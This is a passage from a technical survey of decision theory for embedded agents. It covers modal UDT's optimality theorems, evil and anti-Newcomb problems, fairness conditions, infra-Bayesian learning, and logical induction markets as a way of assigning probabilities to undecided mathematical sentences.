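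3. Suppose the search stopped earlier. The agent would then have proved that some action leads to an outcome better than j, or that an action before i leads to j. It would take that action and, because all its axioms are true, get that outcome. But the table contains no such action. The search therefore stops at i, and the agent gets j.

In modal UDT's own evil problem, for example, action 1 leads to the second-best outcome and action 2 leads to the best. Given this table of actions and outcomes, modal UDT takes action 2.

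An agent can know the payoff of every action and still choose badly, so doing well with that knowledge is more impressive than it may seem. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves the correct payoffs of both notes from the text of the world program, but the agent in *Embedded Agency* still takes the $5 because it acts on a spurious proof. The theorem guarantees that spurious proofs will not mislead modal UDT in this way. However, it does not provide a single axiom that works for every problem. The axiom has to be chosen after the problem, and the strengthened agent has an evil problem of its own.

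Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proved in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a particular rival if modal UDT's axioms are true and prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets.

Suppose the rival takes action 4 and gets the third-best outcome. By extensionality, any agent that takes action 4 gets that outcome, so modal UDT can prove "if I take action 4, I get the third-best outcome". It will stop its search there unless it has already found an action that leads to something at least as good. It does not need to know what outcomes the other actions lead to. The original theorem follows if we choose a rival that always takes the best action.

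Christiano argued that rivals win evil problems because they think for longer. To outwit a UDT agent, a rival has to work out what the UDT agent will do and then decide on its own action. Its success is no more surprising than an agent with eleven years to think doing better than one with ten. On this view, the rival wins because it knows something the UDT agent does not, rather than because it is wiser, and the UDT agent would do equally well if somebody told it what the rival knows.

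This explanation does not fit every rival. An agent that always takes action 2 wins modal UDT's evil problem without any reasoning. Its action is trivial to predict, but it is hard to work out that the action will be rewarded. This is why the theorem requires modal UDT to know the rival's outcome as well as its action.

Christiano also noticed a version of Newcomb's problem in which a hint does not help. Somebody tells a UDT agent that a causal decision theorist would take both boxes, and Omega fills the opaque box according to what a UDT agent does *after hearing this*. If the UDT agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 and the causal decision theorist gets $1,001,000. If the UDT agent also takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty and both get $1,000.

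The theorem does not apply here because the hint leaves out the rival's payoff. Suppose we added an axiom that the rival gets $1,001,000. Modal UDT would conclude that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and would take both. The simulated agent, which has the same axiom, would do the same, so the opaque box would be empty, making the axiom false. So no *true* axiom can give the agent the information it needs to match its rival in this problem.

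Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later found that the added axiom need not describe the problem, because a strong enough consistency axiom can replace the table. If ⊥ is a contradiction, □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, □□⊥ means that PA proves that it proves one, and so on. Any formula of GL without sentence letters is equivalent to some combination of these statements using "and", "or" and "not". An axiom that denies the statement with n boxes also denies all those with fewer boxes, so if n is large enough, the axiom settles whether the formula is true.

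The axiom ¬□□⊥ is enough for modal UDT's own evil problem, but the strengthened agent's evil problem needs an axiom with more boxes. According to the post, the same result should hold for versions of modal UDT with an explicit diagonal step.

Both theorems depend on extensionality. Patrick LaVictoire showed this with two worlds in which an agent can press a button or leave it alone. The first world pays if PA proves that the agent presses the button, and the second pays if PA proves that it does not. Always pressing wins in the first world and never pressing wins in the second, but no modal decision theory wins in both:

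1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything. Every proof search the agent made would succeed, whichever world it was in, so it would do the same thing in both.
2. PA can carry out this reasoning. It therefore proves that if the agent acts differently in the two worlds, PA is consistent.
3. To win in both worlds, the agent needs PA to prove that it presses in the first and does not press in the second. PA would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible unless PA is inconsistent.

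Both problems pass Yudkowsky's test, because the payoff depends only on a prediction of what the agent does. The test is therefore too loose for any modal theory to do best on every problem that passes it. This is partly because the predictor is weak. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* points out that an agent can win in both worlds if the predictor uses a proof system sufficiently stronger than PA. The agent only has to take one action if its own proof search succeeds and another if it fails.

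### Could the agent have done better?

Whether an evil problem counts against an agent also depends on what we compare the agent's result with. We can replace the agent with a different one and see what that one gets, which Fallenstein calls a *physical* counterfactual. Or we can ask what the same agent would have got if it had acted differently, which Fallenstein calls a *logical* counterfactual.

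| Agent and problem | Result for a different agent | Result if the same agent had acted differently |
|---|---|---|
| A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem gets $1,000 | A one-boxer gets $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, because the prediction would have been different too |
| A TDT agent in "Discrimination" takes both boxes and gets $1,000 | Another two-boxer gets $1,001,000 | $0, because the opaque box would still be empty |
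| Modal UDT gets the second-best outcome in its evil problem | An agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome | The second-best outcome, because the simulated agent would have acted differently too |
| Modal UDT gets the middle outcome in Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem | An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome | The worst outcome, according to what PA proves |

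Evil problems look damning under the physical comparison. They do not under the logical one, because nothing the agent could have done would have won the prize. The physical comparison matters to somebody deciding which agent to build, and the logical one to an agent that already exists and has to choose.

The bottom row shows a weakness of the logical comparison. Intuitively, modal UDT should have taken action 1, but if we use PA's proofs to work out what would have happened, we excuse its mistake. We need a better account of what would follow if a program returned something it does not return. Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, raises the same difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A mathematician who supposes a falsehood will accept anything that can be derived from it. If we suppose that a theory gives a different answer to one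 problem, we also have to decide whether its answers to other problems stay the same. If they change, the theory may recommend an action because of the benefits of a different action in another problem.

Philosophers had a similar argument about Newcomb's problem long before anyone wrote about evil problems. One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they are not rich. David Lewis replied in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981) that the predictor reserves the riches for people it expects to choose irrationally, so two-boxers never had a chance of getting the million. A defender of UDT says much the same about an evil problem, but thinks the two cases differ because a two-boxer could have won the million by taking one box, whereas a UDT agent in its evil problem could not have won whatever it did. Lewis would deny that the two-boxer could have won the million. For a causal decision theorist,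 the contents of the box stay the same when we suppose a different choice, so taking one box would have yielded $1,000 less. The logical comparison can therefore distinguish the two problems only for people who have already rejected the causal view.

Schwarz adds that who does better depends on how one measures success. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, players can see whether the million is there. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they see, but the players who see the million are mostly one-boxers. Schwarz agrees that an engineer should consider which situations an agent's character will bring about, but thinks the engineer should then also consider that somebody might punish users of functional decision theory. In another post, Schwarz distinguishes designing an agent from making a decision. A rational agent might bind itself in advance to take one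 box, and would then carry out the plan without deciding anything at the time.

### Worlds in which delusion does not pay

The problem of the pretty and plain boxes comes from *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*. Asymptotic decision theory is a proposal for learning agents in which the agent has a finite list of models of its world and discards those that fail to predict its payoffs. From the rest, it picks the model with the highest predicted payoff and chooses the strategy that does best in it. The agent was supposed to do at least as well as any fixed strategy, but the problem of the two boxes is a counterexample.

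The post responds with a new definition of fairness, which compares an agent with deluded versions of itself. Let A(E) be an agent that optimises for world E, and let A(E′) be the same kind of agent optimising for some other world E′. World E is *regret-free* if, in the long run,

payoff of A(E) in E ≥ payoff of A(E′) in E, for every E′.

In other words, the agent would gain nothing by being wrong about which world it is in.

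The world with the two boxes is extensional, but it is not regret-free. When Omega predicts a fixed learner, that learner earns $5.05 a round. A copy deluded into believing that the plain box always pays would take it every time and average $505, because Omega would still be predicting the original learner. If Omega instead predicts whoever is choosing, the world is regret-free. The delusion no longer helps, because the plain box pays nothing to anyone who always takes it, while the pretty box pays $10.

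The definition also implies that in a regret-free world, the optimiser does at least as well as any fixed strategy on its list. For each strategy, there is a possible world that rewards only that strategy. An agent that believed it lived there would follow the strategy, and by definition that agent could not do better than the optimiser in the regret-free world.

The post nevertheless finds the definition inadequate, because it protects only this one kind of optimiser. One can still build a regret-free world in which some other decision theory always does worse than the optimiser. One could instead call a world fair to a particular agent if that agent would gain nothing from a delusion, but then ordinary problems could count as unfair to simple agents. For example, an agent that always picks the option it believes to be worst takes the $5 in the five-and-ten problem, but would have taken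 the $10 if it had confused the two notes. By this definition the problem is unfair to the agent, although the fault is in the agent's rule.

A coordination problem in the same post has a similar effect. The agent has to match the move of an opponent that chooses with the same probabilities. If the agent always picks the same move, whichever it is, the two are certain to match. An optimiser that divides its choices evenly between equally good strategies matches only half the time. It would do better if it wrongly believed that one move was superior, so this innocent problem is not regret-free for it either.

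Nobody has shown that asymptotic decision theory does well, even in regret-free worlds. The post states a conjecture that it does as well as an agent optimising for any model that continues to predict its payoffs correctly. The author tried to prove the conjecture and then to disprove it, failed at both, and suspects that the conjecture is false.

### What a learner can find out

A learner can also lose because it never sees the evidence it needs. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a condition that excludes such cases. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by its worst case. In the paper's model, the agent does not know what Omega, the predictor, has predicted and assumes the worst. But if an action contradicts a prediction, the model treats that case as logically impossible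 and assigns it no loss.

In Newcomb's problem, this makes the agent take one box. If it takes both boxes, the worst possible case is that Omega predicted this and left the opaque box empty. If it takes one box, the only possible case is that Omega predicted that and put in the million.

The method fails in one version of the problem with transparent boxes. Omega puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone *on seeing it full*. There are four policies:

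| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Empty box | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | Empty box | $1,000 |

The worst policy and one of the two best policies both take only one box when that box is empty. They differ only when the box is full, which an agent following the worst policy never sees. An infra-Bayesian agent that plans to take one box if it is full, and both if it is empty, must still consider that Omega may have predicted two-boxing in both cases. The agent would then see an empty box and take both, as predicted. Since nothing contradicts this pessimistic hypothesis, the agent expects $1,000 and sees no advantage in planning to leave the $1,000 behind when the box is full.

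The post calls a problem *pseudocausal* if this cannot happen. More exactly, there must be an optimal policy such that every suboptimal policy sometimes acts differently from it in a situation that actually arises. The main theorem is that in pseudocausal problems, an infra-Bayesian agent that cares enough about the future can do as well as the best policy. The ordinary version of Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal.

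A little noise makes the transparent version pseudocausal too. Suppose Omega fills the box 1 per cent of the time even when it expects the agent to take both boxes. If the agent always takes one box when it sees the million, it will eventually contradict the pessimistic hypothesis. The probability that this has not happened after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after 100 rounds and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

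Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, doubts that we should expect a learner to succeed without the noise, because the agent would have to stick to the best policy after seeing something that its own assumptions rule out. A commenter replied that a learning agent ought to find a solution despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspects that this is provably impossible, but has not given a proof.

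Learners can fail even if nobody predicts their choices. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two possible worlds in which the agent's first move leads to either permanent bliss or permanent misery. Of the agent's two options, the one that leads to bliss in one world leads to misery in the other. No policy has low regret in both worlds, because by the time the agent knows which one it is in, it can no longer change the result. Learning theorists call such a choice a trap and usually leave traps out of the problems they study.

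Bell and colleagues prove that if payoffs vary continuously with the agent's policy, both an optimal policy and a ratifiable one exist. If payoffs are discontinuous, there may be neither. But continuity does not ensure that a learner will find a good policy. In one of their examples, an agent takes action 1 with probability p. Action 2 pays −100(p − ½)², and action 1 always pays 1 more. The best policy is to choose action 1 with probability 0.505, which earns about 0.5 on average. But action 1 looks better than action 2 under every policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to take action 1 every time, which earns −24. The problem does not single out any agent's source code. The agent loses because it judges actions one at a time, and an agent that compared policies would solve the problem.

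### The anti-Newcomb problem

Kosoy's post *Identity and quining in UDT* uses an evil problem to criticise how UDT agents identify themselves. Omega fills the boxes as in Newcomb's problem, except that it predicts what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is. A UDT agent takes one box, while a causal decision theorist takes both and gets $1,000 more. drnickbone pointed out in a comment that this is one of his problems for TDT, with UDT substituted for TDT.

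Kosoy argues that a UDT agent goes wrong by treating every copy of its source code as itself, wherever the copy came from. Kosoy proposes that an agent should instead do what its *precursor* would have wanted it to do. The precursor is whoever decided which program to build, such as a programmer or an earlier version of the agent. In the anti-Newcomb problem, Omega simulates a UDT agent, whichever agent the precursor builds. The simulated agent takes one box, so the opaque box is full, and the precursor should build an agent that takes both.

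But Omega could simulate an agent that follows Kosoy's own theory, or whichever theory turns out to be correct. Kosoy calls the correct theory XDT and argues that an XDT agent should take both boxes in this case and leave with $1,000. A commenter called Manfred objected that the agent could have had $1,000,000.

| What XDT recommends | An XDT agent gets | A causal decision theorist gets |
|---|---|---|
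| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Kosoy replied that $1,000 is the most anyone can get in this problem. The precursor knows that XDT recommends taking both boxes and cannot change that, so the opaque box will be empty whatever it builds. Manfred answered that this assumes what Kosoy is trying to prove, because the contents of the box depend on what the correct theory recommends. They eventually traced the disagreement to the word "correct". Kosoy means a theory that a rational precursor would build into its agent, given what the theory recommends, while Manfred means the theory whose recommendation leads to the highest payoff.

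The table supports Manfred if the aim is to get money. Taking both boxes ensures that no rival does better than XDT, but only by making everyone poorer, and an optimality test that compares agents only with their rivals does not measure that loss. In Kosoy's favour, once the correct theory recommends taking both boxes, a single precursor that recognises the situation gains nothing by building a one-boxer. Both recommendations are therefore stable by some standard, and extensionality does not help us choose between them.

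Commenters also worried that identifying an agent by its origin would stop it from cooperating with its copies. Kosoy replied that two agents would still cooperate if their precursors' decisions were connected, or if somebody had copied one of the agents after its creation, but not merely because their code happened to match. Wei Dai objected that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could simulate the precursor and learn what it actually built. The agent would then have to consider the alternatives by reasoning from claims it knew to be false, as a UDT agent does. Kosoy suggested that the agent evaluate the alternatives with only as much computing power as the precursor had.

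The exchange also covered randomisation. If Omega penalises anyone who acts like the simulated XDT agent, XDT could choose every option with equal probability, so that no rival would have an advantage. A commenter objected that Omega could penalise those probabilities. Kosoy proposed giving all copies of an agent a shared random password that Omega does not know, so that they could coordinate on an action while remaining unpredictable. The commenter thought that this defeated the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy replied that the restricted class of problems would still include Newcomb's. But randomising evenly does not help in drnickbone's ten-box problem, where outsiders can infer from the tie-breaking rule which box to take.

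Schwarz gives an example with the same structure, in which a father's decision takes the place of Omega's simulation. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. The theory therefore tells him to have children. A causal decision theorist with the same father would also exist, but would remain childless and be happier.

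### Do we need a class of fair problems?

Dai doubts that deciding which problems are fair is useful. He took part in a discussion about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can simulate its predictor and may miss out on the million as a result. He thinks a problem deserves attention if it captures some aspect of the real world. He accepts that defining a class of fair problems can help describe a theory's technical properties, but he suspects that people otherwise do it to justify not solving certain problems. He would rather look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems that we, or AI systems we build, can expect to face.

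The other participant replied that a problem can be real and still be unfair. In some games, for instance, players have a reason to get rid of anyone who is too rational. He also argued that defining classes of fair problems had led to progress, since one class had produced causal decision theory and a wider one timeless decision theory.

They also disagreed about whether a theory that did well on the difficult problems would have to do worse on others. Dai thought it wouldn't, because if two theories each did well on the problems the other didn't, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faced and use the appropriate theory. This works if nobody else responds to the switch, but when Omega simulates a TDT agent, the simulated agent would switch too. The combined theory is also a program, so it has its own evil problem.

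If we follow Dai, we have to ask how often agents will meet problems that work against them in particular. A commenter in another discussion argued that an agent can usually ignore such possibilities, because for every being we can imagine that punishes a given kind of agent, we can imagine another that rewards it. Without evidence for either, the two cancel out. This argument is a good reason not to worry about "Discrimination", but it is less convincing if one kind of agent becomes common enough for others to study.

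Bell and colleagues describe such a case. Self-driving cars tend to drive cautiously, and human drivers have reportedly bullied them. Suppose a manufacturer tests a more aggressive style on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days these are, so they treat the car the same every day, and the test measures how each style performs against drivers who expect a mixture of the two. If the manufacturer then makes every car cautious, drivers learn to cut in front of them, and journeys take longer than cautious journeys did in the test. A single aggressive car that looked like the others would meet drivers who expected it to give way.

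Kosoy admitted having no realistic situation in mind for the anti-Newcomb problem, but Dai suggested one. Suppose most advanced agents in the universe follow UDT and are therefore willing to cooperate with a stranger in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Humans have not yet built such an agent and might do better to build a defector, which would get 3 against a cooperator, while another cooperator would get only 2. Dai imagined an AI built by humans meeting one built by aliens in space, with each deciding whether to arm itself. He concluded that, under Kosoy's theory, the human-built AI should decide according to how closely its designers' reasoning is connected with that of the alien designers.

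## Probabilities for logical facts not yet settled

An agent that reasons only by proof has no basis for answering a question until it finds a proof, and the answers to many questions about its own output have proofs too long to find in time. Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" would have to estimate these answers, but ordinary probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence a probability of 0.

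### Making room for logical ignorance

The standard defence of this is the Dutch book argument. A person's probabilities are *coherent* if no bets that she considers fair would lose her money in every possible state of the world. Suppose she gives a theorem a probability of 0.9. She should then be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the theorem is true. The theorem is true in every possible state, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens, and only a probability of 1 would prevent such a loss.

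One way out, which Ian Hacking suggested in 1967, is to count a state as possible for a person if she does not yet know enough to rule it out. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), developed this idea to solve a puzzle that Clark Glymour had raised. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity on the grounds that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, so it already had a probability of 1. Conditioning on something with a probability of 1 changes nothing, so on the standard account the anomaly could not have made Einstein any more confident in his theory.

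Garber answers that Einstein learned that the theory implies the anomaly, which is a logical fact. To represent such facts, Garber treats "A implies B" as a single unanalysed sentence. Any assignment of true and false to A, B and "A implies B" counts as a possible state, so "A implies B" is false in some states even if A really does imply B. Garber gives the new sentence its intended meaning by requiring B to have probability 1 given A and "A implies B". He proves that a coherent reasoner can meet this condition and still give every such implication a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except implications from a tautology to a contradiction.

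When the reasoner discovers that A implies B, it conditions on that implication as it would on any observation. Garber also considered a looser rule, under which the reasoner sets the probability of B given A to 1 and then adjusts its other probabilities until they are coherent again. But it can do this in many ways, which may raise the probability of A, lower it or leave it unchanged. In Einstein's case no adjustment would be needed, because the anomaly already had a probability of 1.

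Garber's theorem shows that uncertainty about logic can be coherent, but it barely restricts which probabilities a reasoner may assign. A reasoner could treat a claim about a distant digit of pi as an unanalysed sentence and give it a probability of 1 per cent or 99 per cent. In 2004 Haim Gaifman, who devised the story of Eve and Cassandra, proposed requiring coherence only within a limited set of sentences, and sketched a way to assign probabilities to statements of pure arithmetic.

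### Trolling a mathematician

If a reasoner updates in the seemingly natural way, by conditioning on each new theorem, whoever chooses which theorems it sees can influence its probabilities. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski imagines a troll who can push a mathematician's confidence in a conjecture up and down forever while telling the mathematician only true things.

The simplest proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. It applies to any reasoner that never gives a theorem a probability of zero, and whose probabilities can be computed by a program and obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose this reasoner gives sentence A a probability of one half. The troll looks for a theorem B that the reasoner considers at most one half likely given A. The troll then proves only the weaker statement "if A, then B", which is a theorem because B is.

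| Case | Probability before | Probability after learning "if A, then B" |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and B is true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true and B is false | 1/4 | 0 |
| A is false | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The new theorem rules out only the middle case, which is part of A, so the probability of A falls from one half to one third. In general, the update multiplies the odds on A by the probability of B given A, so the odds fall by at least half. Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice and may make people doubt that axiom.

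A diagonal argument shows that the troll can always find a suitable B. If there were none, then given A, every theorem would have a probability above one half and every refutable sentence a probability below one half. A program could then sort theorems from refutable sentences by comparing each probability with one half. But the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "the program sorts G among the refutable sentences". PA can prove what the program outputs by tracing its computation, so PA proves G if the program sorts G among the refutable sentences and refutes G if the program sorts it among the theorems, which means the program is wrong in both cases.

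The argument still works after each update, so the troll can repeat the trick. Ten halvings reduce even odds to 1 in 1,024, a probability below 0.1 per cent. To raise the probability of A, the troll finds a theorem that seems unlikely if A is false, and proves that it follows from "not A". Twenty steps of this kind take the odds from 1 in 1,024 to 1,024 to 1 in favour. If PA can neither prove nor refute A, the troll can keep moving the probability up and down forever.

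The troll can produce extreme confidence in a sentence that somebody later refutes, so the problem matters even to someone who doesn't care what a reasoner believes about undecidable sentences. An unlucky order of proofs could do the same without any troll. Demski was more worried that mathematicians might troll themselves by choosing badly what to prove next. Conditioning on "B is provable" instead of on B does not solve the problem, since a wide range of sentences remains vulnerable. Demski was also reluctant to abandon conditioning, because a reasoner that changes its beliefs in some other way may disapprove in advance of its own future changes and want to rewrite itself.

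Somebody at MIRI suggested that the mistake was to ignore where the information came from. If a person shows you coloured balls from a pit, what you should infer about the rest depends on whether the person is picking them at random. Sam Eisenstat found a prior that includes a model of the source. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes it as follows:

1. Give every sentence a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
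2. Draw sentences at random according to their weights, one after another for ever. Discard any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone.
3. Treat the resulting sequence as the order in which nature announces truths. The probability of a sentence is the probability that it appears anywhere in the sequence.
4. When somebody proves the nth theorem, condition on its being the nth sentence in the sequence.

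Suppose A has a weight of 2 per cent and "not A" a weight of 1 per cent. As long as the announcements leave A open, the next draw has at least a 2 per cent chance of being A, so the probability of A cannot fall below 2 per cent. Likewise, it cannot rise above 99 per cent. The probabilities also converge to limits that depend only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. After enough announcements, the heavily weighted sentences that remain open acquire no new logical connections with each other, and later announcements are unlikely to affect whether the process would draw A or its negation first.

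A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* identifies a weakness in Eisenstat's prior. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 1 per cent. For every other sentence, the guarantee allows the probability to fall below 1 per cent, and for all but finitely many sentences it also allows the probability to rise above 99 per cent. These swings must eventually die out, but they can be almost as wide as before. The prior therefore answers the question about convergence but doesn't ensure that a reasoner has sensible beliefs along the way.

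### Prices for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues ask what it would take to profit from a reasoner's mistakes. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and has to buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* releases a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

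A *trader* is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day n, within a time limit that is polynomial in n, such as n². The strategy is a continuous function that takes the prices so far and gives the number of shares to buy or sell. Continuity ensures that a tiny change in price cannot cause a sudden jump in the order.

A trader's holdings on a given day have a net worth under each assignment of true and false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what the deductive process has proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

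Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. From then on it gains 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never decides. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process has proved "A or B", they are worth at least $10 on every remaining truth assignment.

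A market is a logical inductor if it meets the *logical induction criterion*, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits it. To exploit the market, a trader must find a way to profit without limit, whereas a Dutch book is possible against a reasoner who lacks a single theorem.

The criterion rules out endless swings of the kind a troll causes. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one, and gain at least 20 cents each time. The price must therefore converge. This holds for any computable deductive process, including one ordered by a troll, although the price may swing many times before it settles. The limiting prices are coherent. They are $1 for theorems, zero for refutable sentences, and strictly in between for undecidable sentences.

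### How an algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market. Each day it carries out these steps:

1. Take the next trader from a list that contains every efficiently computable one. A program can generate the list by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit. If a program misses its limit or produces something that is not a strategy, it makes no trade that day.
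2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's orders so that it cannot lose more than its budget on any assignment that is still possible.
3. Combine all the copies into one big trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
4. Set prices at which the big trader's orders for day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on any assignment.

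In a simple example of step 4, there is one sentence and a big trader that buys 10 × (0.30 − price) shares, with the price in dollars. The trader buys one share at 20 cents, sells one at 40 cents, and does nothing at 30 cents, so 30 cents is the price to set.

With many sentences, the big trader's order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. One rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between $0 and $1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so none of its trades can make a profit. The program then tries sets of rational-number prices one after another until it finds one close enough to keep the trader's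 gain within 2^(−n).

The big trader gains less than $1 over all days together, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. The weighted losses of all the copies together cannot exceed $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over every k and b. A copy with weight w can therefore never gain more than $3/w. An exploiting trader has bounded losses, so a copy of it with a large enough budget would trade without restriction and gain more than any such limit. So no trader on the list can exploit the market. The guarantee can be weak, however. The copy of the tenth trader that risks only $5 has a weight of 2^(−15), so it might gain as much as $98,304 in total.

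### Digits of pi

Suppose the sentence for day n states that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the digit is so far out that the deductive process will not reach it until long after day n. Suppose also that one in ten of these sentences is true and that no efficient method can identify which. The table shows what a trader would gain over 1,000 sentences, 100 of them true, if the market always charged the same price.

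| Price | Order for each sentence | Cash from the trades | Payouts on the shares | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | Buy one share | −$60 | +$100 | $40 |
| 10 cents | Buy one share | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| 15 cents | Sell one share | +$150 | −$100 | $50 |

Until the deductive process settles a bet, the bet counts at its worst possible outcome, so the trader must wait for earlier results before it risks much more. But it has unlimited time, so if the price were 5 cents too high or too low on infinitely many days, the trader could profit without limit. The price of the day's sentence therefore tends to 10 cents. Each sentence's price stays near 10 cents until there is reason for it to change, and eventually goes to zero or $1.

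The theorem behind this requires the digits to look random in a precise sense. 7s must make up a tenth of the whole sequence and of every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make from it, even if the rule consults the market's prices. The market reaches the figure of 10 per cent through trading, so nobody has to program it in. If 7s were more common among the digits for even-numbered days, some trader on the list would bet on that, and the prices would come to reflect it.

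Logical inductors also learn patterns that hold without exception. Suppose a slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this in general. The price on day n of "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" tends to $1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run. The sum of the prices of the three separate outputs also tends to $1. An agent could use a market like this to form beliefs about its own code before the code has finished running.

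The market's prices for the consistency of PA behave similarly. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols" tends to $1. But "PA is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, is undecidable, so its price tends to something less than $1. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as one checks all its instances. Logical inductors do not meet this condition, and no computable method can meet it and also have probabilities that become coherent in the limit.

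### What the market learns about itself

A reasoner that has to predict its own behaviour needs to know how far to trust its beliefs. The first relevant property is calibration. Suppose that PA can decide every sentence that costs about 80 cents on its assigned day. If the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent.

Sometimes the proportion of true sentences never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of sentences grouped into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all equivalent to a single claim that some late digit of pi is even. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but by the end of the fourth cluster, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences have the same truth value. In cases like this, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning close to the price.

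The market also comes to price claims about its own prices accurately. The market is a program, so PA can express such claims. For example, there is a claim for each day n that some other sentence's price on that day is between 60 and 70 cents. The claim's own price on day n tends to $1 if the claim is true by a clear margin, and to zero if it is false by a clear margin. The theorem allows intermediate prices for the claim when the other sentence's price is close to 60 or 70 cents, and this exception is essential.

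Finally, the market trusts its later prices, in the sense that today's price for a sentence approaches the price the market expects to set on a given later day. This partly answers Demski's worry, because the market does not expect its prices to move in a predictable direction. The trust also holds conditionally. Even if a sentence's price is low today, its price today conditional on a later price above 95 cents should be about 95 cents or more.

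This is surprising because Löb's theorem prevents a proof-based reasoner from fully endorsing its own future conclusions. The market avoids this obstacle because its trust in its later prices is approximate and comes from experience. It has no proof that those prices are accurate, but traders could profit if it persistently failed to trust them.

### A sentence about its own price

Bob, the rebel in Askell's example, acts only if the forecast of his action is below 50 per cent. The diagonal lemma creates a similar problem for logical inductors. For each day n, it gives a sentence that is true if the inductor prices it below 80 cents that day and false otherwise.

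| Price on day n | The sentence is | Profitable order | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | True | Buy | 30 cents |
| 79.99 cents | True | Buy | 20.01 cents |
| 80 cents | False | Sell | 80 cents |
| 90 cents | False | Sell | 90 cents |

No price is right, and a trader that bought below 80 cents and sold at any other price would always win. But this strategy isn't permitted, because its order jumps from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, and a permitted trader's order has to change continuously with the price. For example, a permitted trader might buy 100 shares for every dollar by which the price is below 80 cents, and sell at the same rate above it. At 70 cents it buys ten shares and gains $3. At 79.99 cents it buys a hundredth of a share and gains about a fifth of a cent.

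If the price stayed 10 cents away from 80 on infinitely many days, this trader would make unlimited profits. The same is true of any other fixed distance, so the price has to converge to 80 cents. It doesn't keep swinging up because the sentence will be true and then down because the higher price will make it false, since traders could profit from those swings. Near 80 cents, a trader can still try to gain more by reacting more steeply to the price, but the market can move the price even closer to 80. By the same argument, the price of "my price today is below p" tends to p for any p strictly between zero and $1.

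Each day's price still falls on one side of 80 cents or the other, which decides whether that day's sentence is true. A trader that buys one share every day, regardless of the price, gains about 20 cents when the sentence is true and loses about 80 cents when it is false, so it breaks even if the sentence is true four days in five. If the proportion of true sentences settles at all, it must settle at 80 per cent, since otherwise a trader could profit from always buying or always selling. To any efficient trader, the price looks 80 per cent likely to land just below the threshold.

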